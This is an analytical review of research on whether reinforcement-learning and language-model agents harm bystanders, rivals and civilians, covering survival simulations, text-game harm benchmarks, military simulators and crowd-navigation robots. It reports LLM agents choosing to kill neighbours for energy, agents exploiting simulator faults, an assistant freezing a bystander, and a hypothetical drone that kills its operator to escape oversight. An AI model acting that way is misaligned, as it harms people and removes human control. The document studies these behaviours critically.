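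The early peaceful phase may be the part of this experiment most relevant to non-combatants. It suggests that an agent will learn to leave people alone if attacking them gains it nothing and loses it time. But the agents stayed peaceful only until the apples ran short. The reward function and the available actions were the same throughout, so a test that ended after 900 episodes would have shown a peaceful population.

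### Who gives way

An agent can also make others worse off without attacking them. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) trained two agents on the same task, crossing a grid to the opposite side. Each received a reward for arriving, a small penalty for every step and a large penalty for a collision, which ended the episode.

They did not. One agent learned to go straight to its target, and the other learned to step aside or wait. The agent that happened to find the reward first became the one that went straight. This arrangement is stable because going straight while the other yields gives the highest reward, yielding gives the second highest, and colliding gives the lowest. Once one agent always goes straight, the other can only yield or crash, and once the other always yields, the first has no reason to slow down. Biologists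 call this the hawk-dove game.

Reddi and Vinnicombe call the straight-moving agent aggressive, but it had no means of attack and gained nothing from the other's delay. Both agents were also penalized for a collision, whereas a heavy vehicle that hits a pedestrian may barely slow down. The result still shows a risk in relying on collision penalties. An agent trained among others that always get out of the way is rarely penalized, so it can learn to depend on them to prevent crashes. This agent would look safe if judged by its number of collisions, but it would endanger someone who could not move aside, such as a wounded person, although the experiment did not test this.

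### Language models in a survival simulation

Scarcity also led some language-model agents to attack in a simulation they had not been trained in. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, based the simulation on Sugarscape, a classic computer model of agents competing for food on a grid. Agents spend energy on every step and die when it runs out. They can move, collect energy, reproduce, share energy with other agents, or kill other agents and take their energy.

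In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each, and there was no other energy in the world. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, attacked in 83% of trials. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models, three from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, never attacked, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. The percentages and their standard deviations are consistent with six trials per model, so 83% would mean five out of six. Six trials are too few to establish that a model is peaceful, because a model that attacked a third of the time would still have about a 9% chance of never attacking in six trials.

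Agents also attacked each other in a longer simulation with energy sources and up to 60 agents. GPT-4o attacked occasionally but shared a great deal, and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked too. This simulation differed from the two-agent test in many ways besides the amount of energy, so, unlike the experiments with apples, comparing the two does not isolate the effect of scarcity. The results give little support to Masumori and Ikegami's conclusion that larger models are more aggressive, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in the two-agent test, and the smaller Gemini model attacked as often as the larger one.

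The prompt gave the agents no goal, and in that sense the attacks were unprompted. But the agents were told that they would die without energy, and that they could "attack and kill other agents in your local view to get their energy". At every step, they filled in a form with a line for naming a target. In a world with no food, killing the neighbour was the only way to gain energy without the neighbour's help. Choosing to attack from a list of options is quite different from discovering, over millions of steps, that a beam with no stated purpose can remove a rival. The researchers found similar behaviour with the milder wordings "attack and eliminate" and "attack", so the word "kill" was probably not responsible.

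Another change of wording, an added sentence saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game, had a much larger effect. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking altogether, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 50%. Masumori and Ikegami take the fall in GPT-4o's rate as a sign that its attacks reflected genuine survival instincts, since they mostly disappeared when the prompt described the situation as a game. A simpler explanation fits the result at least as well. A language model's output depends on the kind of text its prompt resembles, and desperate people in survival stories often fight, while players in a friendly game may not.

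Another experiment in the same paper is also evidence against a survival instinct. The researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone and warned that stepping into it would soon kill them. GPT-4o complied in only a third of trials, as a survival instinct would predict. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every trial, although it had attacked its neighbour half the time when its own energy was running out. Self-preservation is therefore a poor explanation of the attacks, at least for that model. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates are a weak guide to how current models behave.

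### Games that score harm separately

In the worlds with apples and energy, the victim always competes with the attacker. Text adventures include a wider range of characters, and two benchmarks built from them record harm to other characters separately from the game's score.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the earlier one, Jiminy Cricket, in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021). They took 25 commercial adventure games, most of which reward players for solving puzzles, and spent six months marking every morally significant event in more than 400,000 lines of source code. They rated the severity of each harmful act from 1 to 3, with theft at 2 and murder at 3. The agents were rewarded only through the games' original scoring, which often carried no penalty for harm and sometimes encouraged it. One game awards points for gruesomely killing a lizard, and another lets the player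 blow pepper into a butler's face without penalty. In the quickest expert solutions, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

The reward-trained agent, which chose among actions that a language model proposed, scored 3.13 for immorality per episode. An untrained agent that chose from similar proposals scored 2.75. The trained agent's score was about 14% higher, but it completed 3.68% of the games on average against 0.88%, so it did much less harm per unit of progress. The small increase in immorality also depends heavily on which games are in the sample. One game, *Starcross*, in which the trained agent made no progress, accounts for 0.43 of its 3.13 points, more than the whole gap between the two agents.

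Hendrycks and colleagues then added what they call an artificial conscience, a language model trained on moral judgements that rates each proposed action. If the rating passes a threshold, the program subtracts 10 from the agent's estimate of that action's value, which in practice bans it. Immorality fell 39%, to 1.90, and progress hardly changed, at 3.64%. When the researchers replaced the model's imperfect ratings with the true labels, immorality fell to 0.13 and progress to 3.52%.

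They also tried the more familiar method of deducting half a point from the reward for each immoral act. Even with the true labels, this left immorality at 1.26, about ten times its level under the ban. A ban applies from the first step of training, whereas an agent has to learn from deductions and can still earn more overall by accepting them. But a deduction can be based on what an action actually did, while a ban requires judging the action beforehand.

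The second benchmark, MACHIAVELLI (Pan and colleagues, 2023), has 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenarios. It labels killing, deception, theft and other violations, and separately records *disutility*, or harm to other characters' well-being. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) summarises the original finding that agents trained by reinforcement learning without ethical restrictions achieved the most in the games but also behaved least ethically.

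In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained new agents on ten of the games. They measured harm relative to a random agent, whose harm was set at 100, and points as a share of the total available in each game. They trained one agent with a moral penalty, like the one in Jiminy Cricket, that lowered the estimated value of actions a classifier labelled harmful. They also tested their own method, which leaves the reward-trained agent unchanged and mixes its choices with those of a moral classifier during play.

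| Agent in the tests by Mujtaba and colleagues | Points | All violations | Killing | Disutility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on reward alone | 29.7 | 162 | 162 | 177 |
| Trained with a moral penalty | 27.7 | 106 | 102 | 106 |
| Trained on reward, classifier has half the weight | 15.6 | 100 | 101 | 102 |
| Trained on reward, classifier has full weight | 11.9 | 95 | 50 | 96 |

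Training on reward alone raised violations by 62% and disutility by 77% compared with the random agent. Some of this increase may come from greater exposure, since an agent that gets further in a story can meet more characters to harm. But adding a moral penalty removed about nine-tenths of the increase, leaving both measures within about 6% of the random agent's, and lowered the score by only 7%. Most of the extra harm was therefore unnecessary for earning the points.

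Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms the penalty on ethical behaviour, but in these averages the improvement is small. Giving the classifier half the weight reduced total violations to 100, compared with 106 under the penalty, but the agent lost almost half its points. When the classifier had full weight and was set to prevent killing, killing fell to half the random level, but the agent earned no more points than a random one. The method's advantage is that it works on an agent that somebody else has already trained.

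Steering also works in reverse. When the researchers set the classifier to favour harmful actions in the agents trained with the moral penalty, deception, killing and intended harm rose close to the level of the agents trained on reward alone, with no retraining. They present this as useful when the original moral training was mistaken, or when an application calls for the behaviour it suppressed. It also means an operator who can adjust an agent's choices can undo much of its learned restraint. In a real deployment, the resulting harm would come from the steering, even though the agent had learned to avoid it.

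Results on both benchmarks suggest that a moral penalty can reduce harm with little loss of reward, but the loss may be larger outside these games. An agent loses little if a harmless route earns almost as much, and interactive fiction often has several routes to a good ending. In Jiminy Cricket, the agents also completed less than 4% of the games. Experts who completed them scored 14.12 for immorality, although their solutions contained few unnecessary immoral acts, so harmless routes seem to run out later on. In a contested environment, an opponent would have reason to block those routes, which the characters in these stories do not learn to do.

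### From rivals to bystanders

An agent in Gathering attacks because its rival eats apples. A civilian who doesn't compete with an agent gives it no such reason to attack, and the peaceful phase in Perolat and colleagues' experiment suggests that it would not learn to seek such people out. But civilians may fill the only road, occupy a building that offers cover, or be able to report where the agent is. If the agent's reward depends on the road, the cover or staying hidden, removing them would increase its reward, just as removing a rival does in Gathering. This is an inference from the incentives, since none of these experiments included such civilians.

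The apple experiments can't measure harm caused by indifference, because every victim is a rival. The text games include both enemies and passers-by but count them in the same totals, so a rise in killing could mean more dead guards or more dead villagers.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied a true bystander. In their small grid world, an assistant helps one person, the user, while a second person, the bystander, pursues their own goals. The assistant can move boxes that block the way, and its reward depends only on the user.

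The harm here is a loss of control. Yang and colleagues measured control as *empowerment*, which is how much a person's actions over the next three steps determine where things end up. In a simplified case, someone who chooses at random among four moves, each leading to a different square, has 2 bits of empowerment, while someone who ends up in the same place whatever they do has none. The researchers counted the trained assistant as disempowering the bystander if the bystander had less empowerment beside it than beside an assistant that acted at random.

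The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities, and trained assistants with one of two objectives. One objective was to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it, and the other was to maximise the user's empowerment. The bystander ended up disempowered in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the abilities and the objective.

Under the paper's definition, any fall below the random baseline counts as disempowerment, however small, so an assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander could produce a figure near 50% by chance. When the assistant had a body and could move only the boxes next to it, the figures were between 43% and 61%, which is weak evidence that training made things worse for the bystander.

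The 96% is much harder to attribute to chance. It came from the goal-inferring assistant when it could move any box and also freeze the bystander for three steps. Without the ability to freeze, the figure was 58%. The assistant learned to freeze the bystander repeatedly when the bystander tried to move while the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. If so, the harm was instrumental, even though the bystander was not a rival and did not intend to interfere.

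With the same power, the assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in only 27% of layouts. Its objective assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to stop them. The baseline also lowers this figure, because an assistant acting at random presumably freezes the bystander now and then. Even so, the difference between 27% and 96% shows how much the choice of objective can matter when an agent can interfere effectively.

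In other layouts, the assistant's behavior was closer to harm by indifference. In one, the bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box at any time but learned to leave it there, because freeing the bystander never helped the user. In another, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. It had no information about what the bystander wanted, and its reward gave it no reason to move.

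Yang and colleagues changed the assistant's objective to count the bystander's empowerment equally with the user's. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user's reward fell significantly. They note that no established rule settles how much weight each person should get, and that the method is harder to apply with several bystanders because the assistant needs to know what actions each can take. In a crowd with an opponent in it, the assistant would also have to work out which people to include.

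## What happens in combat simulations that contain civilians?

Five published environments for training combat agents contain two armed sides and no civilians. Researchers who used them measured how often the agents won and how many units each side lost. Two other studies include civilian harm in the description of a strike, but they train a program to label the strike as proportionate or disproportionate, not to fight.

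### Two armed sides

Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School train agents in Atlatl, a simple wargame on a map of hexagons. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (Black, 2024) used it to develop agents for larger battles, and *Using Convolution Neural Networks to Develop Robust Combat Behaviors Through Reinforcement Learning* (Cannon and Goericke, 2021) used it to study which tactics agents learn.

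Two projects at the US Army Research Laboratory used the video game StarCraft II. In *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) trained an artificial commander to lead a desert attack called TigerClaw in a modified version of the game and in OpSim, a military planning simulator. In *Utility of Doctrine with Multi-agent RL for Military Engagements*, Basak, Zaroukian and colleagues (2021) set eight simulated marines against eight others. In *Scalable Semantic Non-Markovian Simulation Proxy for Reinforcement Learning*, Mukherji, Parkar and colleagues (2023) describe the fifth environment, a small grid on which two teams race to capture each other's base.

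| Environment | What earns points | What costs points |
|---|---|---|
| Atlatl (Black) | Holding cities, damaging enemy units | Cities the enemy holds, damage to own units |
| TigerClaw in StarCraft II (Goecks and colleagues) | 10 for destroying an enemy unit, 10 for crossing a river valley | 10 for losing a unit, 10 for retreating across the valley |
| TigerClaw in OpSim (Goecks and colleagues) | 0.5 for damaging an enemy, 1 for destroying one | The same amounts for own units, and 0.01 per kilometre from the goal at every step |
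| Eight against eight (Basak and colleagues) | 10 for each enemy killed, 200 for winning | Nothing |
| Grid game (Mukherji and colleagues) | 400 for shooting an opponent, 250 for winning | 200 for being shot, 250 for losing, and a charge of 2 to 200 for each action |

None of these scores depends on harm to anyone outside the two sides, and the agents have no information about such people. Black's standard observation has 18 layers, which cover the units and their health, the terrain, the owner of each city, the phase of the game and the score. In OpSim, the agent receives 17 facts about each of its units, such as position, ammunition and the enemies it perceives.

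Air-combat research has a similar emphasis. In *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024) grouped the literature into 24 studies and recorded eleven characteristics of each, including the mission and the learning method, but none concerning civilians. Only four of the studies include missions against surface targets, and most of the others involve aircraft fighting or pursuing other aircraft. Gorton and colleagues want more work on combat beyond visual range, where pilots depend on long-range sensors. Airliners could be present in such combat, but training with only allies and enemies gives an agent no incentive to learn to recognise them.

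Many of these agents will never control a weapon. Most of the studies in the survey aim to give human pilots better simulated opponents, and a landscape without people may be good enough for that. But the survey also covers agents for unmanned combat aircraft. It describes how developers in a US defence research programme loaded a dogfighting agent into a modified F-16, and the agent flew the aircraft on several sorties against simulated adversaries.

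The five environments show that a researcher can train and publish a combat agent without deciding how it should treat civilians. They are all American, and there are too few of them to show how rarely civilians appear in military reinforcement learning as a whole.

### What an agent learns when no civilians are present

An agent trained in these environments can't have learned to seek out civilians, because it has never gained anything by harming one, and it can't have learned to spare them either. In a crowded street, it would act as it does in an empty one, unless its sensors misidentified the people as enemies. Without such an error, any harm to civilians would come from indifference to them.

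The cities in Atlatl are grey hexagons without inhabitants. On a map with one city, a side earns 24 points for each phase it controls the city and 100 for destroying an enemy unit at full strength. Five phases of control are therefore worth more than destroying the unit.

Cannon and Goericke tested how the value of a city changes what agents do. Two units faced one stationary enemy, with a city in a corner of the map. They trained five agents at each of three city values. When the city was worth nothing, all five learned to destroy the enemy and then stay where they were. When it was worth 60 points a turn, all five went around the enemy and occupied the city. At 20 points, the best plan was to engage the enemy first and then take the city. Three agents learned this, but the other two always went straight to the city and earned about 60 points less than they would have by fighting first.

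A single number thus determined whether the agents fought at all. If the city had inhabitants, that number would also affect how much fighting happened near them, even if the designer had chosen it only to make the game interesting. The agents' strong response to the value of a place gives some reason to expect that they would also respond to a penalty for harming civilians. But two agents missed the best plan, which shows that training can fail to find the most rewarding policy even on a small map with three units.

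The simulations also leave out soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. In Atlatl, a unit that falls below half its strength disappears, and the other side receives points for the unit's remaining strength. In a real battle, many of that unit's soldiers would still be alive, and some would be protected from attack. OpSim gives a larger reward for destroying an enemy than for damaging one, so the agent has a reason to keep firing at a damaged enemy even if that enemy can no longer fight. The agent has twelve possible actions, including firing and calling for artillery, but none for accepting a surrender.

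### Protecting what the score counts

The casualties reported in these papers are losses among the fighting units, but they still provide some evidence about whether a trained agent can learn to protect something. In 100 test battles in OpSim, Goecks and colleagues compared their trained commander with one that followed rules written by military experts. On average, the trained commander lost about 0.4 units per battle and destroyed 8.4 enemy units, while the rule-based commander lost about 4 and destroyed 5.4. The trained commander had learned to fight only with its tanks and armoured infantry and to keep its more vulnerable units away from the enemy.

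The commander lost points when its units were destroyed, so it learned to avoid losses. A penalty for civilian deaths might work the same way, but civilians would be harder to protect. The commander could order its vulnerable units to stay back, but it can't give orders to civilians, who may live right where the fighting happens. Keeping its own units alive also helps it win, apart from any penalty.

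Even with the penalty, Goecks and colleagues found that their trained policies would sacrifice units if doing so raised the final score. In the StarCraft II version, losing one unit to destroy one enemy leaves the score unchanged, and losing one to destroy two gains 10 points. They note that a human commander might not accept such a sacrifice, and that balancing the penalty against the other goals is difficult. In the game that Basak and colleagues used, the agents lose no points when one of their marines dies. A death lowers their expected score only by making further kills and the 200-point win less likely.

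Agents can also exploit faults in a simulator. In early experiments by Goecks and colleagues, the agent learned to move its armoured vehicles across terrain that was supposed to be impassable. Researchers often notice such behaviour only when they inspect the policy after training. A simulator with civilians could have a similar fault, such as counting people hit by a shell but not people killed when a building collapses on them. An agent penalised for civilian deaths could then learn to bring down buildings, reducing the recorded harm while increasing the actual harm.

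### The cost of adding a population

None of these papers explains why it leaves out civilians, but computing time is a plausible reason. Basak and colleagues note that the number of training steps an agent needs grows with the number of possible states, and every added civilian multiplies the possible states. The agents that Goecks and colleagues trained in StarCraft II, without a crowd, needed more than 40 million steps, which took at least five days at 8 million steps a day.

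Mukherji and colleagues built their grid game to run quickly. It ran up to about a thousand times faster than StarCraft II or AFSIM, a detailed simulator that the US Department of Defense uses. They then recreated the game in the two slower programs and tested whether a policy trained on the grid still worked there. The best single agent won 97.6% of its games on the grid and all of its games in both slower programs. This is useful for developers, but it also means that they can move a policy into a more realistic simulator when it has never encountered a civilian.

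Simulating how a population reacts to violence would take even more work. The US military's research agency, DARPA, explored this kind of modelling in the late 2000s. According to Goecks and colleagues, its COMPOEX programme linked models of political, economic and social effects to help military and civilian leaders plan large campaigns. They object that adding a new element to such systems takes slow and expensive manual work. The five training environments have no population that could turn against an attacker, so agents trained in them can't learn restraint from a backlash.

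### A fine for unsafe actions

The grid game deducts 200 points for an "unsafe or illegal" action, such as trying to walk into a mountain or off the edge of the map, and only 2 points for a valid one. The larger penalty has nothing to do with harming people. Mukherji and colleagues point out that a penalty doesn't guarantee an agent will avoid these moves, so their simulator also stops them from taking effect.

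The game is more informative about how large a penalty should be. At first, an agent lost 400 points for being shot, as many as it gained for shooting an opponent, and it learned to hide behind the mountains instead of trying to win. The researchers halved the penalty to 200 and got what they considered a more balanced policy. If an agent is equally likely to shoot its opponent or be shot, it gains nothing on average from a duel under the original penalty, but 100 points under the lower one. When the penalty for firing without ammunition was high, the agent avoided shooting altogether, so the researchers set it at only 10 points.

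A heavy penalty for harming civilians could have the same effect in a crowded city, where almost any shot carries some risk. A developer who wanted the agent to win more often would be tempted to reduce the penalty, as these researchers did. That was harmless in the grid game because the agent bore the extra risk of being shot, but reducing a penalty for civilian deaths would put civilians at greater risk.

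Even if the 200-point penalty applied to civilians, an agent that killed one to shoot an opponent would still gain about 200 points overall.

### Labelling a strike as proportionate

In the 2026 conference paper *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, Maathuis turned the legal rule against excessive civilian harm into a learning task. Each case describes a strike by its civilian injuries, civilian deaths and military advantage, each rated low, medium or high, and by whether it damages civilian objects. This gives 54 possible cases. The program labels each case "proportional" or "disproportional", gaining 10 points if the label matches a rule based on expert knowledge and losing 10 if it doesn't.

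After 1,000 training episodes, the program classified all 54 cases correctly, 34 as proportional and 20 as disproportional. It had trained on these same 54 cases, so the perfect score shows that it had memorised the experts' answers, not that it could judge a new kind of case. Maathuis presents the task as a Markov decision process, but the software draws each case at random, regardless of the program's previous answer. The program therefore never faces a case that results from a strike it approved.

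Maathuis then trained a second version in which injuries included psychological harm. The number of disproportional cases rose from 20 to 22, and the program again matched every answer. The increase came from the experts' rule, which the program reproduced. It would presumably have reached 100% accuracy with a much more permissive rule too.

Maathuis's companion paper, *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations Based on SARSA and PPO Models*, tests two other learning methods on the same task. SARSA resembles Q-learning, but it updates its estimates using the action it takes next instead of the best one available. PPO adjusts the policy directly and limits the size of each change. PPO labelled every case correctly, whether or not psychological harm was counted, though Maathuis acknowledges that it may have overfitted. SARSA was right in about 44% of cases, and about 41% when psychological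 harm was counted.

Those SARSA results are worse than tossing a coin. If the correct answers were the same as in the Q-learning paper, a program that always answered "proportional" would have scored 63% in the first version. Maathuis attributes the results to insufficient exploration and the way SARSA builds new estimates on old ones. But the reported rewards don't fit the reported accuracy. SARSA earned about 48 points per episode in the first version, almost the same as the Q-learning program that got everything right, while a program that was right only 44% of the time would lose points on average. A mistake in testing the program or recording its answers seems at least as likely as a weakness of the method, so the result is weak evidence about whether proportionality is hard to learn.

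Both papers leave out the main reason an agent might fail to show restraint, which is that the forbidden strike could help it win. The program has nothing to gain from approving a disproportionate strike. If it also earned 25 points for every strike that went ahead, rejecting a disproportionate strike would still earn 10 points, but approving it would earn 25 − 10 = 15. The program would then learn to approve all 54 cases, even though the experts' rule and the penalty for breaking it had not changed. Any bonus above 20 points would have this effect.

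The program is also given its facts as labels such as "low" and "high", whereas a commander under fire has to estimate how many civilians are inside a building and how many would die, and may get both wrong. The labels reduce military advantage to three levels, a kind of simplification the ICRC objects to in target profiles. Maathuis suggests adding noise and missing information in future work. That would make the labelling more realistic, but a test of restraint would also have to reward the agent for military success and count how often it carried out strikes that the rule forbids.

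### The drone that attacked its operator

The best-known story about a military agent harming someone it should have spared describes an experiment that never took place. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. A human operator had the final say on each strike. In his account, the operator sometimes refused, so the drone killed the operator. After its trainers penalized this, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to stop it.

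After the story spread, Hamilton told the Society that he had misspoken. The story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and the Air Force had never run such a simulation. No one had trained a drone, so the story is not evidence about what agents learn.

Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible. The incentive he described is a clear example of instrumental harm, and agents in Gathering did learn to remove a rival that was in their way. But the drone could learn to attack its operator only if the simulator included an operator it could attack, and if it did so during training and the refusals then stopped. Two studies in the survey by Gorton and colleagues trained agents to suppress enemy air defences, the mission in Hamilton's story. One of those agents controls only the aircraft's manoeuvres, so it couldn't have learned to shoot anyone.

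The operator in the story is also a poor stand-in for a civilian, because the drone gains by killing the one person who can veto its strikes, and most civilians near a missile site have no such power. A real experiment with the same result would show that an agent can learn to remove human control, but not how it treats people who live nearby.

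## Do agents trained in crowds learn to keep people safe?

Agents trained in crowds learn to avoid people because researchers put bystanders in the simulation and reduce an agent's reward when it hits one. The combat agents in Atlatl and OpSim had no such training. But people in a crowd also try to avoid the agent, and much of its good safety record depends on their doing so. Crowds without an opponent are therefore a useful comparison for conflict, where that cooperation may be missing.

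### Why a cautious robot freezes

Trautman and Krause (2010) described the "freezing robot problem" in *Unfreezing the robot*. When a crowd is complex enough, the robot's planning software rates every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours, even though a person could usually get through.

Such a robot treats people as moving obstacles. It predicts each person's path separately, with less certainty the further ahead it looks. Suppose it can predict a person's position three seconds ahead only to within a metre on either side. It could then treat a corridor four metres wide as blocked by two people walking abreast, even if they end up leaving plenty of room.

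*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that better prediction isn't enough. A robot that knew everyone's future path exactly would still treat those paths as fixed and look for a route through the remaining space. Each additional person takes up some of that space, so the best route gets longer or riskier as the crowd grows. Three friends walking shoulder to shoulder can block the robot completely, even though they would move apart to let it through.

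People get through crowds by making room for each other, and Trautman built this into the robot's predictions. The software starts with a separate prediction for each person and for the robot. It then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor that is small when two paths come close together at the same moment. For two paths a distance d apart, the factor is

1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²),

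where h sets the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the paths repel each other. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if both would occupy the same spot, about 0.40 at a distance of h, and 0.99 at 3h. If the robot and a pedestrian are heading straight for each other, a future in which neither turns loses 99% of its weight, while one in which both step well aside loses very little. The robot follows its own path in the most probable combination.

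In Trautman's model, the robot predicts that a person will make room, but if the person keeps coming, the observations outweigh that prediction and the robot goes around. Trautman rejected the simpler assumption that everybody gives way to the robot, because it would make the robot "obnoxious" and potentially dangerous.

He tested the method in a busy university cafeteria and collected data on 488 runs. At nearly one person per square metre, the version that also modelled people's likely destinations did about as well as humans steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. It was cautious, but trying to avoid everyone led it to make abrupt evasive manoeuvres. In one run, the robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people.

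This robot planned its route with a model fitted to recorded human paths and did not learn from reward. But robots that learn from reward can freeze too. If the penalty for a collision is large enough, standing still may bring more reward than trying to cross. Agents in the grid game similarly hid behind mountains when the penalty for being shot was too large.

### How a robot learns to cross a crowd

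In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) trained a simulated robot to cross a square three metres wide among 11 to 16 pedestrians. At each step, the robot observes its own position and velocity, the direction and distance to its goal, and the relative positions and velocities of the nearest pedestrians, listed in order of distance. If there are too few pedestrians to fill the list, each empty place holds a filler value that represents someone far away. The robot also observes a few numbers that summarise the whole crowd, such as how many people are within a certain radius.

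The robot then chooses a movement, the pedestrians move according to a hand-written rule, and the simulator returns a reward. The reward includes a penalty for collisions and a second part that reflects progress and discomfort. Discomfort begins when the robot enters a person's personal zone and grows as it gets closer, with a separate exponential cost inside a smaller "intimate" zone. Leaving out the weights on each term, the software calculates a score called the potential:

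potential = −(distance to goal) − η × (total discomfort).

At each step, the robot receives the new potential times the discount factor, minus the old potential. A step towards the goal raises the potential, and a step into somebody's personal zone lowers it. The multiplier η shrinks as more people gather around the robot. Without it, discomfort would add up person by person, as the injury penalty did in the square, and could outweigh progress towards the goal.

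A robot that squeezes past someone loses reward as it approaches and regains it as it moves away. These changes cancel over a whole episode, leaving only the difference between the discounted final potential and the initial one. The discomfort term therefore signals during training that a collision is near, but frightening people barely lowers the robot's total reward. The collision penalty does not cancel.

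### More people, more collisions

Researchers usually report how often a robot succeeds, collides or runs out of time. *TASC* (2026) describes the timeout rate as the standard proxy for freezing. A collision rate means little without the timeout rate, because a robot that never moves will rarely hit anyone. In many tests, the first collision ends the episode, which counts as a failure. Zhang and colleagues instead distinguished robots that reached the goal without touching anyone from those that reached it after a collision.

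They compared their robot with three other learned ones and two hand-written rules. One rule, ORCA, gives each party a share of the responsibility for avoiding a collision. The other, the social force rule, treats people as if they repelled each other. Both rules had the exact positions and velocities of everyone present, which the learned robots lacked. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the robot reached its goal without a collision.

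| Method | 11 pedestrians | 15 | 19 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' robot | 96.2 | 94.8 | 93.6 | 86.4 |
| LSTM-RL (learned, no discomfort term) | 91.2 | 85.8 | 80.8 | 74.8 |
| DS-RNN (learned) | 43.6 | 36.2 | 22.0 | 12.0 |
| SARL (learned) | 47.0 | 34.0 | 16.6 | 9.8 |
| ORCA (hand-written) | 95.2 | 92.8 | 83.6 | 74.8 |
| Social force (hand-written) | 42.6 | 40.6 | 30.0 | 29.0 |

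With 21 pedestrians, or 2.33 per square metre, the best robot still reached its goal more than 98% of the time. That figure includes the roughly one crossing in eight in which it touched someone before arriving.

The discomfort term helped only when it shrank in dense crowds. With 21 pedestrians, a robot trained with only the collision penalty crossed safely in 79.6% of episodes. Adding the discomfort term at full strength gave 80.4%, a difference too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs. Using a multiplier to shrink the term gave 86.4%.

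Changing what the robot observed had a much larger effect. In one version, the researchers removed the limit on how many neighbours the list could hold, and safe crossings fell from 94.8% with 15 pedestrians to 25.4% with 17 and 2.0% with 21. The reward was the same, so the drop did not come from a weaker incentive to avoid people. The network had never learned to use the places in the list that now held pedestrians, because in training they had always held the filler value. A higher penalty probably wouldn't have helped, because the situation never arose in training.

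Robots with other tasks also do worse in larger crowds. *Towards Adaptive Interaction Strategies for Human Companion Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot that accompanies a user through a crowd. Its success rate was 81% with 5 pedestrians, 65% with 10, 33% with 15 and 26% with 20. Failures include losing the user, so the collision rate can't be worked out from these figures. In sparse crowds, a poor robot is more likely to crash than freeze. *SPLC* (2026) used a dataset of medium-quality runs among six pedestrians in a circle with a four-metre radius, or about 0.12 pedestrians per square metre. Collisions ended 23.6% of the runs and timeouts only 0.2%.

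Early results come from similarly sparse crowds. Zhang and colleagues report that CADRL, a well-known crowd learner from the late 2010s, and several later systems were tested at no more than 0.10 people per square metre. The densest test in their own study was 23 times as dense, so a good result from that period is weak evidence about safety in a packed station.

### Learning to drive among copies

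Self-play has produced the most impressive safety record for an agent trained among other road users. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple that runs 38,400 small worlds at once, with up to 150 road users in each. One training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in less than ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

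A single neural network controlled every road user. Each agent gained reward for reaching points on its route, staying in its lane and moving forward. It lost reward for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian, with an extra penalty at high speed, and for leaving the road, running a red light, reversing or accelerating uncomfortably. Most rewards and penalties varied randomly in size between agents, and no agent could observe another's. Cautious drivers therefore had to cope with others that lost little reward by crashing. By design, up to 5% of agents were also occasionally blind to other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply for no reason.

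The pedestrians were small agents, as little as 0.8 metres across, that used the same network and equations of motion as the cars. They therefore also learned during training, and each received a penalty for collisions, though the size of the penalty varied.

More training made these agents safer. In a test where blocked lanes forced all traffic to merge into one, agents trained for 100 million steps left their lanes and crashed. After 100 billion steps, all of them got through without an incident.

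The fully trained agents averaged 17.5 years of driving, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States. But the researchers measured the agents' record in Gigaflow itself, where the agents drove among copies of themselves. They also reduced the random noise and set every road user to prioritise safety for this test.

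The policy also set records on three outside benchmarks, where conditions were less favourable. On one, nuPlan, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. If each scenario lasted 14 seconds, the upper end of the range the researchers give, it collided once every 17 minutes. The researchers inspected all 15 collisions and attributed nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, two to other vehicles running red lights, and four to pedestrians who walked into the car while it was stopped or taking evasive action. Even if all these explanations are right, the gap between 17 minutes and 17.5 years shows how much a safety record depends on the test and on the other road users.

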